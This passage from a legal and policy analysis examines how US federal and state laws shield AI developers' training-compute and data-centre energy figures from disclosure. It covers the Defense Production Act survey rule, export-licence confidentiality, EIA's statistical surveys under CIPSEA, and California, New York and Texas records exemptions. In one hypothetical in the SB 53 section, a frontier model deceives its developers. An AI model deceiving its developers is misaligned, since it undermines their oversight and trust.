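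Subsection (d) bars anyone from publishing or disclosing the survey answers if the company has asked for confidential treatment or the President deems them confidential. The company does not have to give reasons or show that the information is secret. An official therefore could not release a survey answer containing a developer's FLOP total, even if the developer had already published that total.

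Only the President can override this protection, and only by determining that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The act defines national defence broadly, to include energy production, homeland security and space. A president could plausibly publish the power demand of large clusters because electricity planners needed it, but would find it much harder to justify publishing a FLOP total just because researchers or journalists wanted it. The clause names the President, although presidents delegate many of their powers under the act, including the power to run surveys.

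Anyone who wilfully breaks the secrecy rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer. Until 1992 the fine for refusing was only $1,000.

Whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3 is not completely settled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) does not include it. The list omits both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes that no court has considered, so the absence proves little. The clause does not have to cite Exemption 3, because Congress wrote it in 1950.

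The clause probably qualifies, at least when a company has requested confidentiality, because officials must then keep the information confidential unless the President intervenes. In 1988, the D.C. Circuit accepted a trade statute that similarly makes protection depend on the company's request, covering information "designated as proprietary by the person submitting" it. The argument for the clause is weaker when no company has asked and the government relies on the President's power to "deem" information confidential, because the clause sets no criteria for using that power. Commerce Department regulations treat all survey answers as confidential, but a developer still has reason to request confidentiality.

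It is also unclear whether officials may share survey answers with other agencies. From 1953 to 1992, subsection (d) had a second paragraph that expressly barred disclosing price-control records to most other federal agencies. The rest of the subsection has never mentioned other agencies. One could infer that Congress knew how to ban sharing within the government and chose not to for ordinary survey answers. That seems the better reading, since the department often runs these surveys at the request of the armed services and other agencies.

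### Licence filings for AI chips

A company that wants to export advanced AI chips often needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The application can reveal a lot about a foreign data centre. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires the department to send congressional committees details of certain applications, including the applicant, the end user and its location, and an estimated value. If the estimate is $600 million and each chip sells for about $30,000, the buyer is getting about 20,000 chips, enough for the cluster in the earlier example.

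The 2018 export-control law protects these filings through a clause in the U.S. Code section titled *Enforcement*. Officials must withhold information they obtain in connection with a licence application, a reporting or record-keeping requirement, an investigation or "other operations" under the law. The protected information includes the licence itself and the government's decision on it. The clause cites Exemption 3, as any law passed since 2009 must do to qualify under that exemption.

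Courts have long supported this kind of secrecy. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit let the department withhold even the names of companies and people licensed to export to the Soviet Union (Justia, 1987). The statute then protected information obtained for or concerning licence applications. The current clause is wider, so it would also cover a chip maker's mandatory report about sales that needed no licence. In April 2026 a trial judge in Washington accepted the current clause as a withholding statute in a case brought by the law firm Husch Blackwell.

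The Secretary of Commerce can release the information without the exporter's consent after determining that release is in the national interest. This is a broader ground for disclosure than the President has under section 705(d).

The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand any licence filing, and the department must hand it over. The committee may not disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that keeping it secret is contrary to the national interest. This could soon matter for AI chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings that December at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer. A committee investigating those allegations could read the relevant licence and investigation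 files, but a single member could not lawfully publish a buyer's chip count from them.

The export clause does not help a developer that builds its cluster in Texas with chips bought in the United States, because the developer normally has no export filing to protect. The department would need another source, such as a survey, to learn how many chips the developer has.

These laws can also expire. The previous export-control act lapsed in 2001, and the President used emergency powers to keep its regulations in force. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, argued that the department could no longer withhold licensing data. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), holding that the emergency law also preserved the confidentiality rule. Section 705 will expire too unless Congress renews it. If it lapsed, prosecutors could still charge anyone who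 had already leaked survey answers. Protection against later disclosure would be less certain, because the president has no obvious emergency power to keep a domestic industrial survey confidential. The developer could still rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act.

### The 2024 compute-reporting proposal

The government came closest to using section 705 for regular compute reporting in September 2024, when BIS proposed a rule to replace its single survey, sent on 26 January that year, with quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024).

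A company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- run any AI training that used more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come to possess a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

The model in the earlier example, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been below the first threshold. The second threshold corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time, if each performs about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit number format. The proposal did not specify a format, and in an 8-bit format the chip is about twice as fast, so about 50,000 would have been enough. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

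Under BIS's counting rule, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third would have counted as two operations, as it does in the formula C = 6ND. Without that rule, a developer could have halved its reported total by counting each multiplication and addition together as one operation.

Reports would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each would have covered plans for the next six months, so a report on 15 April would have included a training run planned for September. Those plans would probably be more valuable to a rival than the FLOP total of a finished model, because the rival could use them to time its own releases or order chips first.

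The first report could be a short email. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer, and follow-up questions with a deadline of seven days. The questions had to cover these topics:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and how they were protecting them
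- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously
- other information about safety, reliability or national security

The list did not expressly include the exact number of operations, although BIS could have asked for it under the first topic. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal also required companies to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster.

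A company that stopped these activities would have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS expected the thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies. With so few respondents, a published total could have revealed a good deal about individual companies. If only two companies had reported, each could have subtracted its own figure from the total to find the other's.

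BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. It promised that every answer would receive the full protection of section 705(d). Companies commenting on the proposal itself got much less protection. They had to mark each confidential passage, explain which law protected it and supply a public version, and BIS would publish any comment whose file name did not begin with the right letter. A developer that described its cluster in a comment could therefore have had the description published because it misnamed a file, whereas the same description in a quarterly report would have been confidential automatically.

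The proposal ended when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review the actions they had taken under the order.

By then BIS had some data. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* noted in September 2024 that the department had collected responses to the January survey from major developers and compute providers. The responses do not appear to have become public. Revoking the order did not make them easier to obtain, because section 705(d) protects them independently of the order. The act also gives the department the power to conduct surveys, so it could send out another without a new law as long as section 705 remained in force.

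### Secrecy in the 2026 bills

If Congress creates a new way to collect compute data, the wording of the statute will determine whether Exemption 3 applies. If a bill only requires the regulator to protect trade secrets and does not cite Exemption 3, a FLOP total would fall under the ordinary rules of Exemption 4.

The bill with the most detailed known provisions is the first version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would have independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government, assess how they manage catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary would have to set up a secure way to submit the assessment reports and a process for protecting trade secrets. The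 bill also provides for rules on how developers must justify their redactions.

The July bill would have exempted the assessment reports and their supporting materials from FOIA, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, and developers could have redacted the public versions while giving the regulator complete copies. The exemption would have covered a FLOP total in those materials, but it might not have covered one sent separately, for example to show that a model was below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. In that case, the department would have needed Exemption 4 to withhold the total.

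State attorneys general could also have opted in to receive some of the reports. FOIA does not apply to state governments, so a FOIA exemption would not by itself have stopped a state from releasing its copy. A bill that shares compute data with states needs a separate confidentiality rule for the states' copies.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues compare the revision with two other proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in who would hold compute data.

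The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations. FOIA covers records that an agency holds, so requesters generally could not obtain a developer's data while only one of these private organisations held it. FOIA would apply to the data once the organisation passed it to the department. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Their applications could contain compute data, much as an export application contains details of a chip order, but the export-control clause would not protect these applications because they would be filed under a different law.

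The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the "inputs" to its development. Compute is an obvious input, and the agency could hardly enforce a limit on it without collecting figures. Exemption 4 could protect a FLOP total that the evaluators copied from the company's logs. It might not cover their own measurements of how efficiently the cluster ran, because those might belong to the government, like the hearing-aid tests in the earlier case. Developers therefore have a particularly strong reason to want an Exemption 3 clause in this bill.

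The same drafting question arises for the bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised the bill as much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, but a bill that is weak on safety can still protect company data thoroughly. If the final text of any of the four proposals does not cite Exemption 3, Exemption 4 is the default for commercial information.

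### How the protection compares with Exemption 4

| | Exemption 4 | Section 705(d) | Export-control clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the company keeps private | Anything collected under section 705, if the company asks or the President deems it confidential | Licence filings, required reports, investigation files and related records |
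| Must release be likely to cause harm? | Yes, in the view of most courts that have ruled | No | No |
| Who can choose to release it? | Almost nobody, because of the Trade Secrets Act | The President, on national-defence grounds | The Secretary of Commerce, in the national interest |
| Penalty for wrongful disclosure | Under the Trade Secrets Act: a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of job | A fine, up to a year in prison, or both | None in the clause, but the Trade Secrets Act may apply |

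The harm test makes the biggest difference for old figures. If a journalist asked in 2027 for a FLOP total that a developer reported in the 2024 survey, Exemption 4 would require the department to explain how releasing a three-year-old number could still hurt the company. Under section 705(d), the department would only have to show that the number came from the survey and that the company had asked for confidentiality. The two clauses also protect material that may not be commercial, such as a description of safety tests.

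Section 705(d) and the export-control clause protect information strongly, yet they give officials more discretion than Exemption 4 does. Each authorizes a senior official, but not a judge or a requester, to release a figure that the Trade Secrets Act would otherwise keep secret.

An individual can be fined up to $100,000 under either section 705(d) or the Trade Secrets Act. Section 705(d) itself sets a maximum of $10,000, but a general federal sentencing law allows courts to impose the higher amount for an offence of this grade. Section 705(d) requires prosecutors to prove that the disclosure was wilful, but it applies to "any person", which would include a contractor hired to analyse the survey, whereas the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal employees.

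Marking a document confidential does not give a developer these stronger protections. If a developer volunteers a FLOP total during a model review, it has to rely on Exemption 4, even if another office in the department holds the same number from a section 705 survey. A cautious developer might therefore ask the department for a formal section 705 demand before providing the figure.

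## Confidentiality in statistical surveys of data centres

Companies that answer a section 705 survey can keep their figures from the public, but officials can still act on them and can probably pass them to other agencies. A federal agency running a statistical survey can prevent this by promising, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), to use companies' answers only to produce statistics. No regulator, tax inspector or prosecutor may then use those answers against the company. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, plans to survey nearly every sizeable data centre in the United States on these terms.

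### How the pledge works

CIPSEA, which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, protects answers only if the agency collects them exclusively for statistical purposes and pledges to keep them confidential. If EIA leaves the pledge off a form, the act does not protect companies' answers to it, even if the agency uses them only to calculate averages.

The Federal Register's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) gives the wording of EIA's pledge. EIA promises companies that "your responses will not be disclosed in identifiable form without your consent" and warns that any EIA employee or agent who makes identifiable information public faces a fine, jail or both. The offence is a felony with a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, whereas leaking a section 705 answer carries at most one year in prison.

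A statistical purpose means describing or analysing a group without identifying its members. EIA could use a developer's answer to calculate how much electricity Virginia's data centres consume, but not to decide whether that developer had broken a rule.

Answers count as identifiable if a reader could reasonably infer, even indirectly, whom they describe, so deleting the company's name is not always enough. The act protects both the organisations that supply answers and those the answers describe. It would therefore probably protect an AI developer that rents a site if the landlord's answers described the developer's workloads.

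CIPSEA treats disclosure under FOIA as a non-statistical use, so EIA can refuse a request under Exemption 3. Withholding statutes passed since 2009 must cite Exemption 3 specifically, and the 2018 text appears to mention only FOIA in general. A requester might object on that ground, but a court would probably reject the objection because Congress was re-enacting a protection from 2002 and plainly meant to keep survey answers out of FOIA.

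No official can waive the CIPSEA pledge, whereas the President can waive confidentiality for section 705 answers. Releasing a CIPSEA answer for a non-statistical purpose requires the respondent's consent. The Federal Register notice also describes information submitted under such pledges as immune from legal process, so a litigant could not subpoena it from EIA.

EIA has had to narrow its confidentiality promise once. Until 2017, it told companies that only its own staff and sworn agents would see their answers. But under a 2015 law, the Department of Homeland Security screens federal agencies' internet traffic for malware, and its staff might see part of an answer while examining a suspicious packet. EIA now tells companies about this screening. Homeland Security may use what it sees only to protect against cyber threats, so the change does not give regulators access to the answers.

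Outside researchers can apply to work with individual survey answers, but they must explain why they cannot answer their question with public data, according to EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026). If EIA approves the project, the researcher's employer signs an access agreement, and the researcher takes CIPSEA training, affirms US citizenship and signs a non-disclosure agreement. The researcher then becomes a temporary agent of EIA and reads the data at its headquarters in Washington. EIA expects about 20 people a year to go through this process. Staff of other agencies and of state governments may also apply, but only to build statistical evidence.

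### What happens to answers on ordinary EIA forms

Most of EIA's electricity forms carry no such pledge, for reasons that date from the agency's origins. During the 1973 oil embargo, the government depended on figures that energy companies volunteered, and Maksimov quotes a witness who told a Senate committee that people were "afraid of being taken for suckers". Congress responded by giving federal energy officials the power to demand data. It also made the data easy for the rest of the government to obtain, because it wanted someone to check the companies' claims.

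EIA (2025) groups ten of these forms as its Electric Power Surveys, which go to the businesses that generate, transmit and sell electricity. The agency publishes many of the answers by company or by power plant. Anyone can look up how much electricity a particular utility sold last year and how much it earned from the sales. The agency may likewise publish how much electricity a data centre generates if it runs its own gas turbines.

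EIA withholds some answers on these forms from the public, such as what certain plants pay for fuel, but not from other federal agencies. In its standard notice, it warns companies that it must give their individual data to agencies that request them for official use, and that those agencies may use the data for regulation or law enforcement.

CIPSEA requires statistical agencies to tell respondents in advance if they might use the answers for anything other than statistics. A data-centre operator can therefore learn from the form's notice who might read its answers.

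### St. Regis and the Justice Department

Congress arrived at this strict separation after enforcement agencies had twice tried to use companies' survey answers.

In the first dispute, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating acquisitions by the St. Regis Paper Company. The Census Bureau could not legally hand over the forms the company had filled in, so the commission demanded the copies that St. Regis had kept. The company refused, pointing out that the government had promised to keep census answers confidential.

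In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could obtain a company's own copies of its census forms. The Court reasoned that the census law restricted what officials could do with the forms they held and did not mention the company's copies. Justice Black dissented, arguing that the government was breaking its promise. Congress evidently agreed with him, because in 1962 it made the retained copies immune from legal process and barred their use as evidence without the company's consent.

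The amendment protects only the copy of the form. An investigator can still demand the sales ledgers from which the company took its answers. The distinction matters because the company would have kept the ledgers anyway, whereas the form exists only because the government asked for it.

In the early 1990s, antitrust lawyers at the Justice Department asked EIA for figures that individual companies had reported in its surveys, which EIA wanted to keep confidential. The Justice Department's legal office concluded that energy law required EIA to hand them over. Although that office was part of the department requesting the data, its opinions normally bind the whole executive branch, so EIA had little room to refuse.

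The Census Bureau's statute protected the forms in its possession but not the copies that companies kept. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) had no comparable statute, so the Justice Department could ask it directly for survey responses. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) gave EIA and other statistical agencies the protection that the bureau already had.

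It is less clear that CIPSEA solves the problem in *St. Regis*. The act restricts agencies, their employees and their agents, and does not appear to contain anything like the 1962 amendment on retained copies. A regulator with the power to demand documents might therefore ask an AI developer for its own copy of an EIA form. The developer could cite the government's statement in the Federal Register that answers are immune from legal process, and the regulator could reply that a notice cannot add a protection that Congress left out. A cautious developer might not keep a copy of the form, but it would still have its electricity bills.

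Congress can also weaken a confidentiality promise after an agency has made it. In 2001 the Patriot Act let the Attorney General ask a court for identifiable records held by the federal education statistics agency, for use in terrorism investigations. A future Congress could create a similar exception for data centres.

### What Form EIA-872 would collect

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872). Voltgrid News reported that the survey would go every year to data centres whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt, and that EIA would publish the results only in aggregate under CIPSEA. According to 商傳媒, the survey would cover separate buildings, clearly marked-off parts of buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

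A one-megawatt site is small for the AI industry. At the efficiency assumed in the earlier example (6 × 10^25 FLOP for about 58 gigawatt-hours), it could perform roughly 10^25 FLOP in a year if it did nothing else. The survey would therefore cover almost any site that could train a model above the EU's threshold, along with many that have nothing to do with AI.

The survey will probably be mandatory, but companies have no duty to answer it yet. The letter that EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, sent Senator Warren in April (EIA (2026)) points to a mandatory survey, and the proposal covers every eligible site instead of a sample, which would be difficult if answering were voluntary. But EIA describes the new form as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its long-running survey of commercial buildings is voluntary. The letter is the better guide because it concerns this project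 specifically.

CIPSEA protects compulsory answers as fully as voluntary ones, so EIA could fine companies that do not respond and still be unable to show a regulator the answers it receives.

The proposal describes the questions only as covering "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics", but EIA's time estimate suggests that they are detailed, and clearly more than a request for an annual total. EIA expects 1,400 responses to take 12,200 hours, or about 8.7 hours each. By comparison, the agency's new annual manufacturing survey, Form EIA-847, has about 60 questions and should take 4,500 respondents 8,484 hours, or less than two hours each (Federal Register (2026)). At the same pace, 8.7 hours would be enough for about 280 questions, though the real number could be much lower because a question about servers may take longer to answer than one about a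 fuel bill.

None of the known topics is training compute, but some of the answers could still reveal a good deal about it. If a site reports using 150 gigawatt-hours in a year, that is enough electricity for about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the example's efficiency. The site could not have done more training than that during the year. The true amount might be far lower, since the site may have been used mostly to answer users' questions.

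Maksimov wants EIA to require AI data centres to report training separately from inference, which is running a finished model for its users. Energy analysts would use the split to forecast demand. It would also turn the ceiling into something closer to an estimate. If the same site reported using 40% of its electricity for training, the example's efficiency would imply about 6 × 10^25 FLOP; at 90%, it would imply about 1.4 × 10^26. Maksimov also lists installed computing capacity and the utilisation of AI hardware among the figures analysts need. With those, EIA would need almost no assumptions about the chips.

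An operator that objects to such questions has until 26 January 2027 to comment. EIA must then send the form to the White House budget office for approval and invite a second round of comments. At this stage of the manufacturing survey, EIA put the form and instructions on its website and allowed 30 days for comments. If it does the same for the data-centre form, approval is unlikely before the spring. EIA intends to run the first survey in 2027 and ask about 2026.

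### The pilots and Form 861

The voluntary pilots that EIA began in March have a weaker legal basis. EIA ran them under a "generic clearance", the budget office's advance approval for small studies that test questions. This spares the agency a full round of notices for each study, but answers must be voluntary. In its announcement, EIA asked each of the 196 companies to report on at least one data centre in the region studied.

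The questions also covered on-site generation and how efficiently each building delivers power to its computers. The agency tailored a subset of the questions to each location, so no company had to answer all of them. A second round was to cover at least three more states, and Abbey expected to finish both rounds by the end of September.

Neither the announcement nor Abbey's letter mentions a confidentiality pledge. The letter says that the answers will not count as official statistics but that EIA can use them in research reports and white papers, including public ones. This does not mean that EIA intends to name companies. Unless the questionnaires included a pledge, the pilot answers have only the ordinary protection of Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, and another federal agency might be able to obtain them. Companies that took part can check what the questionnaire promised them.

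Congress has created another source of data-centre figures. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The law is mainly about building permits and who pays for the grid, but it also requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, as 商傳媒 reported. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, described the Senate's version as requiring utilities to report electricity sales to data centres separately from other sales.

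Utilities fill in Form 861, and EIA publishes each utility's answers separately. If it does the same with the new figures on sales to data centres, the figure for a utility with only one such customer would reveal that customer's consumption. EIA could prevent this by withholding some of the figures when it revises the form. Otherwise, a company might report its annual electricity use to EIA under a law that makes leaking it a felony, while EIA publishes nearly the same number from the company's utility.

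| | 2026 pilots | Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Form 861 (to be revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Data-centre companies | Data centres of 1 MW or more | Electric utilities |
| Compulsory? | No | Probably | Yes |
| CIPSEA pledge? | None announced | Yes | No |
| What EIA publishes | Possibly research reports | Aggregate statistics | Figures for each utility |
| Could a regulator use one company's answers? | Perhaps, if there was no pledge | No | Yes |

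The overlap covers only electricity sales. A utility does not know how many servers a customer has or what those servers are doing, so the answers that reveal the most about compute would appear only on Form EIA-872.

### What a safety regulator could not do with the answers

Suppose a developer tells California that none of its models has crossed 10^26 operations, the state's threshold for a frontier model. The developer trains at the site that used 150 gigawatt-hours, and it reported a training share of 90% to EIA. An EIA statistician who knew about the developer's claim would have good reason to doubt it, because the electricity was enough for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. But the statistician would commit a crime by telling California.

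The mismatch would not prove that the developer had lied, because it might have trained several smaller models at the site, repeated a failed run or used inefficient chips. A developer could also split a single large run between sites, so the answer for one site would make the model look smaller than it was. The survey answers would give a regulator a reason to ask questions, which is often how an investigation starts, but CIPSEA prevents them from being used that way. It also prevents EIA from using them to clear an honest developer whose claim they support.

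CIPSEA is stricter than the rules for the EU's data-centre database, which let the Commission and national governments read the figures for individual sites. Under CIPSEA, the officials who supervise AI developers would have about as little access to such figures as a journalist.

An alternative is to let a safety regulator see the answers while still withholding them from the public. Companies would not have to report twice, and someone could compare what they tell different agencies. But EIA would then be asking companies for evidence against themselves on a form meant for energy planning, which might make the figures worse for both purposes. Companies would also save very little, since EIA estimates that its whole survey costs about $1.16 million a year, or a little over $800 per response, which is trivial beside an electricity bill for 150 gigawatt-hours.

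The regulator would do better to collect its own data. CIPSEA protects the answer a company gives EIA, but it does not make the underlying electricity use secret from everyone else. A regulator with the necessary powers could demand meter readings and training logs from the company, or get the readings from the utility. Grid authorities are starting to build such records. Federal energy regulators have approved a register of customers that use 50 megawatts or more in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, according to 商傳媒. The register is meant to keep the grid stable, so a safety agency would still need legal authority to use it.

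The developer could also consent to the release of its survey answer. A developer accused of understating its compute might be glad to, since an answer given to a different agency for a different purpose would be persuasive evidence in its defence. Regulators should be wary of demanding consent from every developer, because one that expects to have to waive the confidentiality pledge has little reason to trust it.

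Even the published totals could help the regulator a little if EIA separated training from inference. Suppose developers declared training runs totalling 10^27 FLOP in a year, which would take about 970 gigawatt-hours at the example's efficiency, while EIA found that US data centres used 5,000 gigawatt-hours for training. Experiments, failed runs and models below the reporting threshold would explain some of the gap, perhaps all of it. If the gap kept growing, the regulator would have grounds to inspect more developers but would have to choose them without EIA's help.

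## State public-records laws and their exemptions

FOIA applies only to federal agencies, so a California official cannot cite Exemption 4 to withhold a developer's FLOP total. Every state has its own public-records law with its own exemptions, so a figure that is confidential in one state may be public in another.

States also differ on who may request records. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, limits this right mainly to its own citizens, and the US Supreme Court upheld that limit in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). The limit is only a small obstacle for a rival firm, since any Virginian can file the request on its behalf.

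California and New York have written special exemptions for the safety filings that AI developers send them. But utilities and local authorities probably hold more compute data than either state's AI regulator, mostly as water and electricity records, and they have to apply exemptions that legislators wrote for other purposes.

### What SB 53 exempts

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, exempts these documents from the California Public Records Act:

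- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office of Emergency Services
- reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models, which large developers summarise for the office, usually every three months
- reports from "covered employees", the staff responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, who can report dangers or violations of the law

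Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the exemption appears to cover their reports too. It may not cover every warning from a developer. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority could be a police force. The exemption refers only to incident reports submitted to the office, so the police would need a different exemption, such as the one for investigative files, to withhold the warning.

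Like FOIA's exemptions, this one still allows officials to release a report. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a California appeals court held that someone can sue to block a release, but only if another law prohibits that release. A developer would have its strongest case for blocking release of the internal-use summaries, because SB 53 also requires the office to restrict them to staff with a "specific need to know".

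### Redactions in published documents

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, in addition to the transparency reports described earlier. Developers may redact either document where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

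Neither document has to contain a compute figure, but a framework might. A developer could commit to repeating its safety tests whenever training compute grows by a certain factor, and then black out the factor. No official has to approve the redaction first. A records request would not reveal the factor, because the developer keeps the original and the state may have only the version on the developer's website. After five years, the developer can delete the original, and nobody can then check whether the redaction was justified.

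### Passing reports to other officials

California's Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The law does not require them to redact the report, notify the developer or get the recipient to promise confidentiality.

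The clause omits the internal-use summaries in the codified version on the legal research site Counsel Stack, so officials have no express permission to pass them on. The omission makes sense because these summaries are the filings most likely to describe an unreleased model.

Another state agency that receives an incident report can probably rely on the same exemption, because it covers the report regardless of which agency holds it. The Public Records Act does not apply to the Legislature, which has its own open-records law and exemptions. A federal agency would apply FOIA. A state exemption cannot serve as a withholding statute under FOIA's Exemption 3, so the agency would probably have to show that any compute figure in the report met Exemption 4.

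### A FLOP total inside and outside an exempt report

The 6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example is below California's threshold. Suppose the developer trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the new model deceives its developers in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. The report form has fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not for training compute. The developer might still include the total to show that the model is a frontier model, since the duty to report applies only to those.

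The total would then be exempt because SB 53 exempts the whole report. California officials normally have to release the parts of a document that no exemption covers. If the same total appeared in another document, that document would need its own exemption.

Suppose the developer writes to the office to explain why it has filed nothing about the older model, and the letter gives that model's exact training compute. SB 53 does not exempt the letter, because it is not an incident report, a risk assessment or an employee report.

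The same problem could arise at the California Department of Technology. Starting in January 2027, the department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, taking into account advice from industry and whether outsiders can verify that a model meets the definition. A developer might support its advice with figures from its training runs, and SB 53 would not exempt those figures from disclosure either.

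Both departments would have to use the general exemptions in the Public Records Act. California has no broad exemption for confidential commercial information, so the best substitute is the trade-secret privilege in the state's rules of evidence, which the Act incorporates. Its definition of a trade secret is broader than FOIA's, so a FLOP total could qualify. The privilege does not apply if it would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice, which should prevent developers from using it to hide proof that they lied about the threshold.

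A catch-all exemption also covers cases where the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Under this exemption too, a department could justify withholding a current model's total more easily than an old one's. The developer could avoid the problem by stating in its letter that the model took less than 10^26 operations, without giving the exact total.

### New York's version

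New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act by late March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, including the five-year retention period. The rules on filings differ more:

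| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the state's records law | Incident reports, internal-use risk assessments, employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use risk assessments |
| What officials may pass on | Incident reports and employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries |
| Who may receive them | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities |
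| Trade-secret risks | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials may consider them |
| Express exemption for the recipient's copy? | No | Yes, under New York's records law |

New York gives its officials more freedom to share reports but also protects the shared copies better. That protection does not extend to copies held by federal agencies or regulators in other states, which would apply their own records laws.

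The New York exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to" section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send summaries of those assessments is in section 1422. A requester could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries. A court would probably disagree, because section 1421 requires large developers to have a framework for assessing these risks, and the law directs the state's new AI office to let developers submit the summaries confidentially.

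A more serious gap could appear if the office collected compute figures, either through its power to add reporting duties or through the disclosure statement that large developers must renew every two years. The RAISE Act's exemptions would probably not cover those figures. The office could not create an exemption by regulation, because New York's Freedom of Information Law requires exemptions to come from a statute.

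The office would have to rely on that law's general exemption for trade secrets and for business information whose release would cause "substantial injury" to a company's competitive position. The injury requirement resembles the harm test that the US Supreme Court removed from Exemption 4 in 2019. A developer that had to report the same FLOP total to both governments might therefore find it easier to keep the figure secret at the federal level than in New York, especially once the model was a few years old.

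### Smart meters in Texas

A data centre's utilities know how much water and electricity it uses, regardless of what its owner tells an AI regulator. In Texas, a city-owned utility may have to release those usage figures, unless a smart meter collected them.

Section 552.1331 of the *Texas Government Code*, as reproduced by FindLaw, exempts information that a government-operated utility collects through an "advanced metering system", which gathers data at regular intervals over an automated wireless or radio network. The exemption includes usage and billing information, but customers can still see their own records. The Texas Legislature's definition of a government-operated utility includes electricity suppliers, and the City of Austin Utilities list usage and billing figures among the information they keep confidential. The records law generally does not cover private utilities.

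The exemption took effect in June 2021 as part of H.B. 872, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas § 552.1331*. The bill also changed the state's Utilities Code, which had required utilities to keep a customer's usage secret if the customer asked. Utilities now may not disclose it unless the customer asks them to.

State representative Diego Bernal wrote the bill behind section 552.1331 to stop payday lenders from getting data about households, but the section does not mention households. In February 2026, the Texas Attorney General let the city of Corpus Christi withhold a car-wash chain's water bills during a drought because smart meters had collected the data (KRIS 6 News, *Car wash water usage data kept secret despite historic drought*).

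Later that year, a San Antonio television station asked for three years of water records for 36 data centres. The San Antonio Water System refused to release records from after it introduced smart meters, around 2023. It cited the car-wash ruling, according to KSAT's *Texas law shields San Antonio-area data center water usage from public records*. Bernal told the station that the utility was "absolutely not" reading the bill as intended.

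The utility's reading fits the law's wording better, because the definition of a smart meter doesn't depend on who the customer is. Courts also usually give little weight to a legislator's later account of what a law was supposed to mean.

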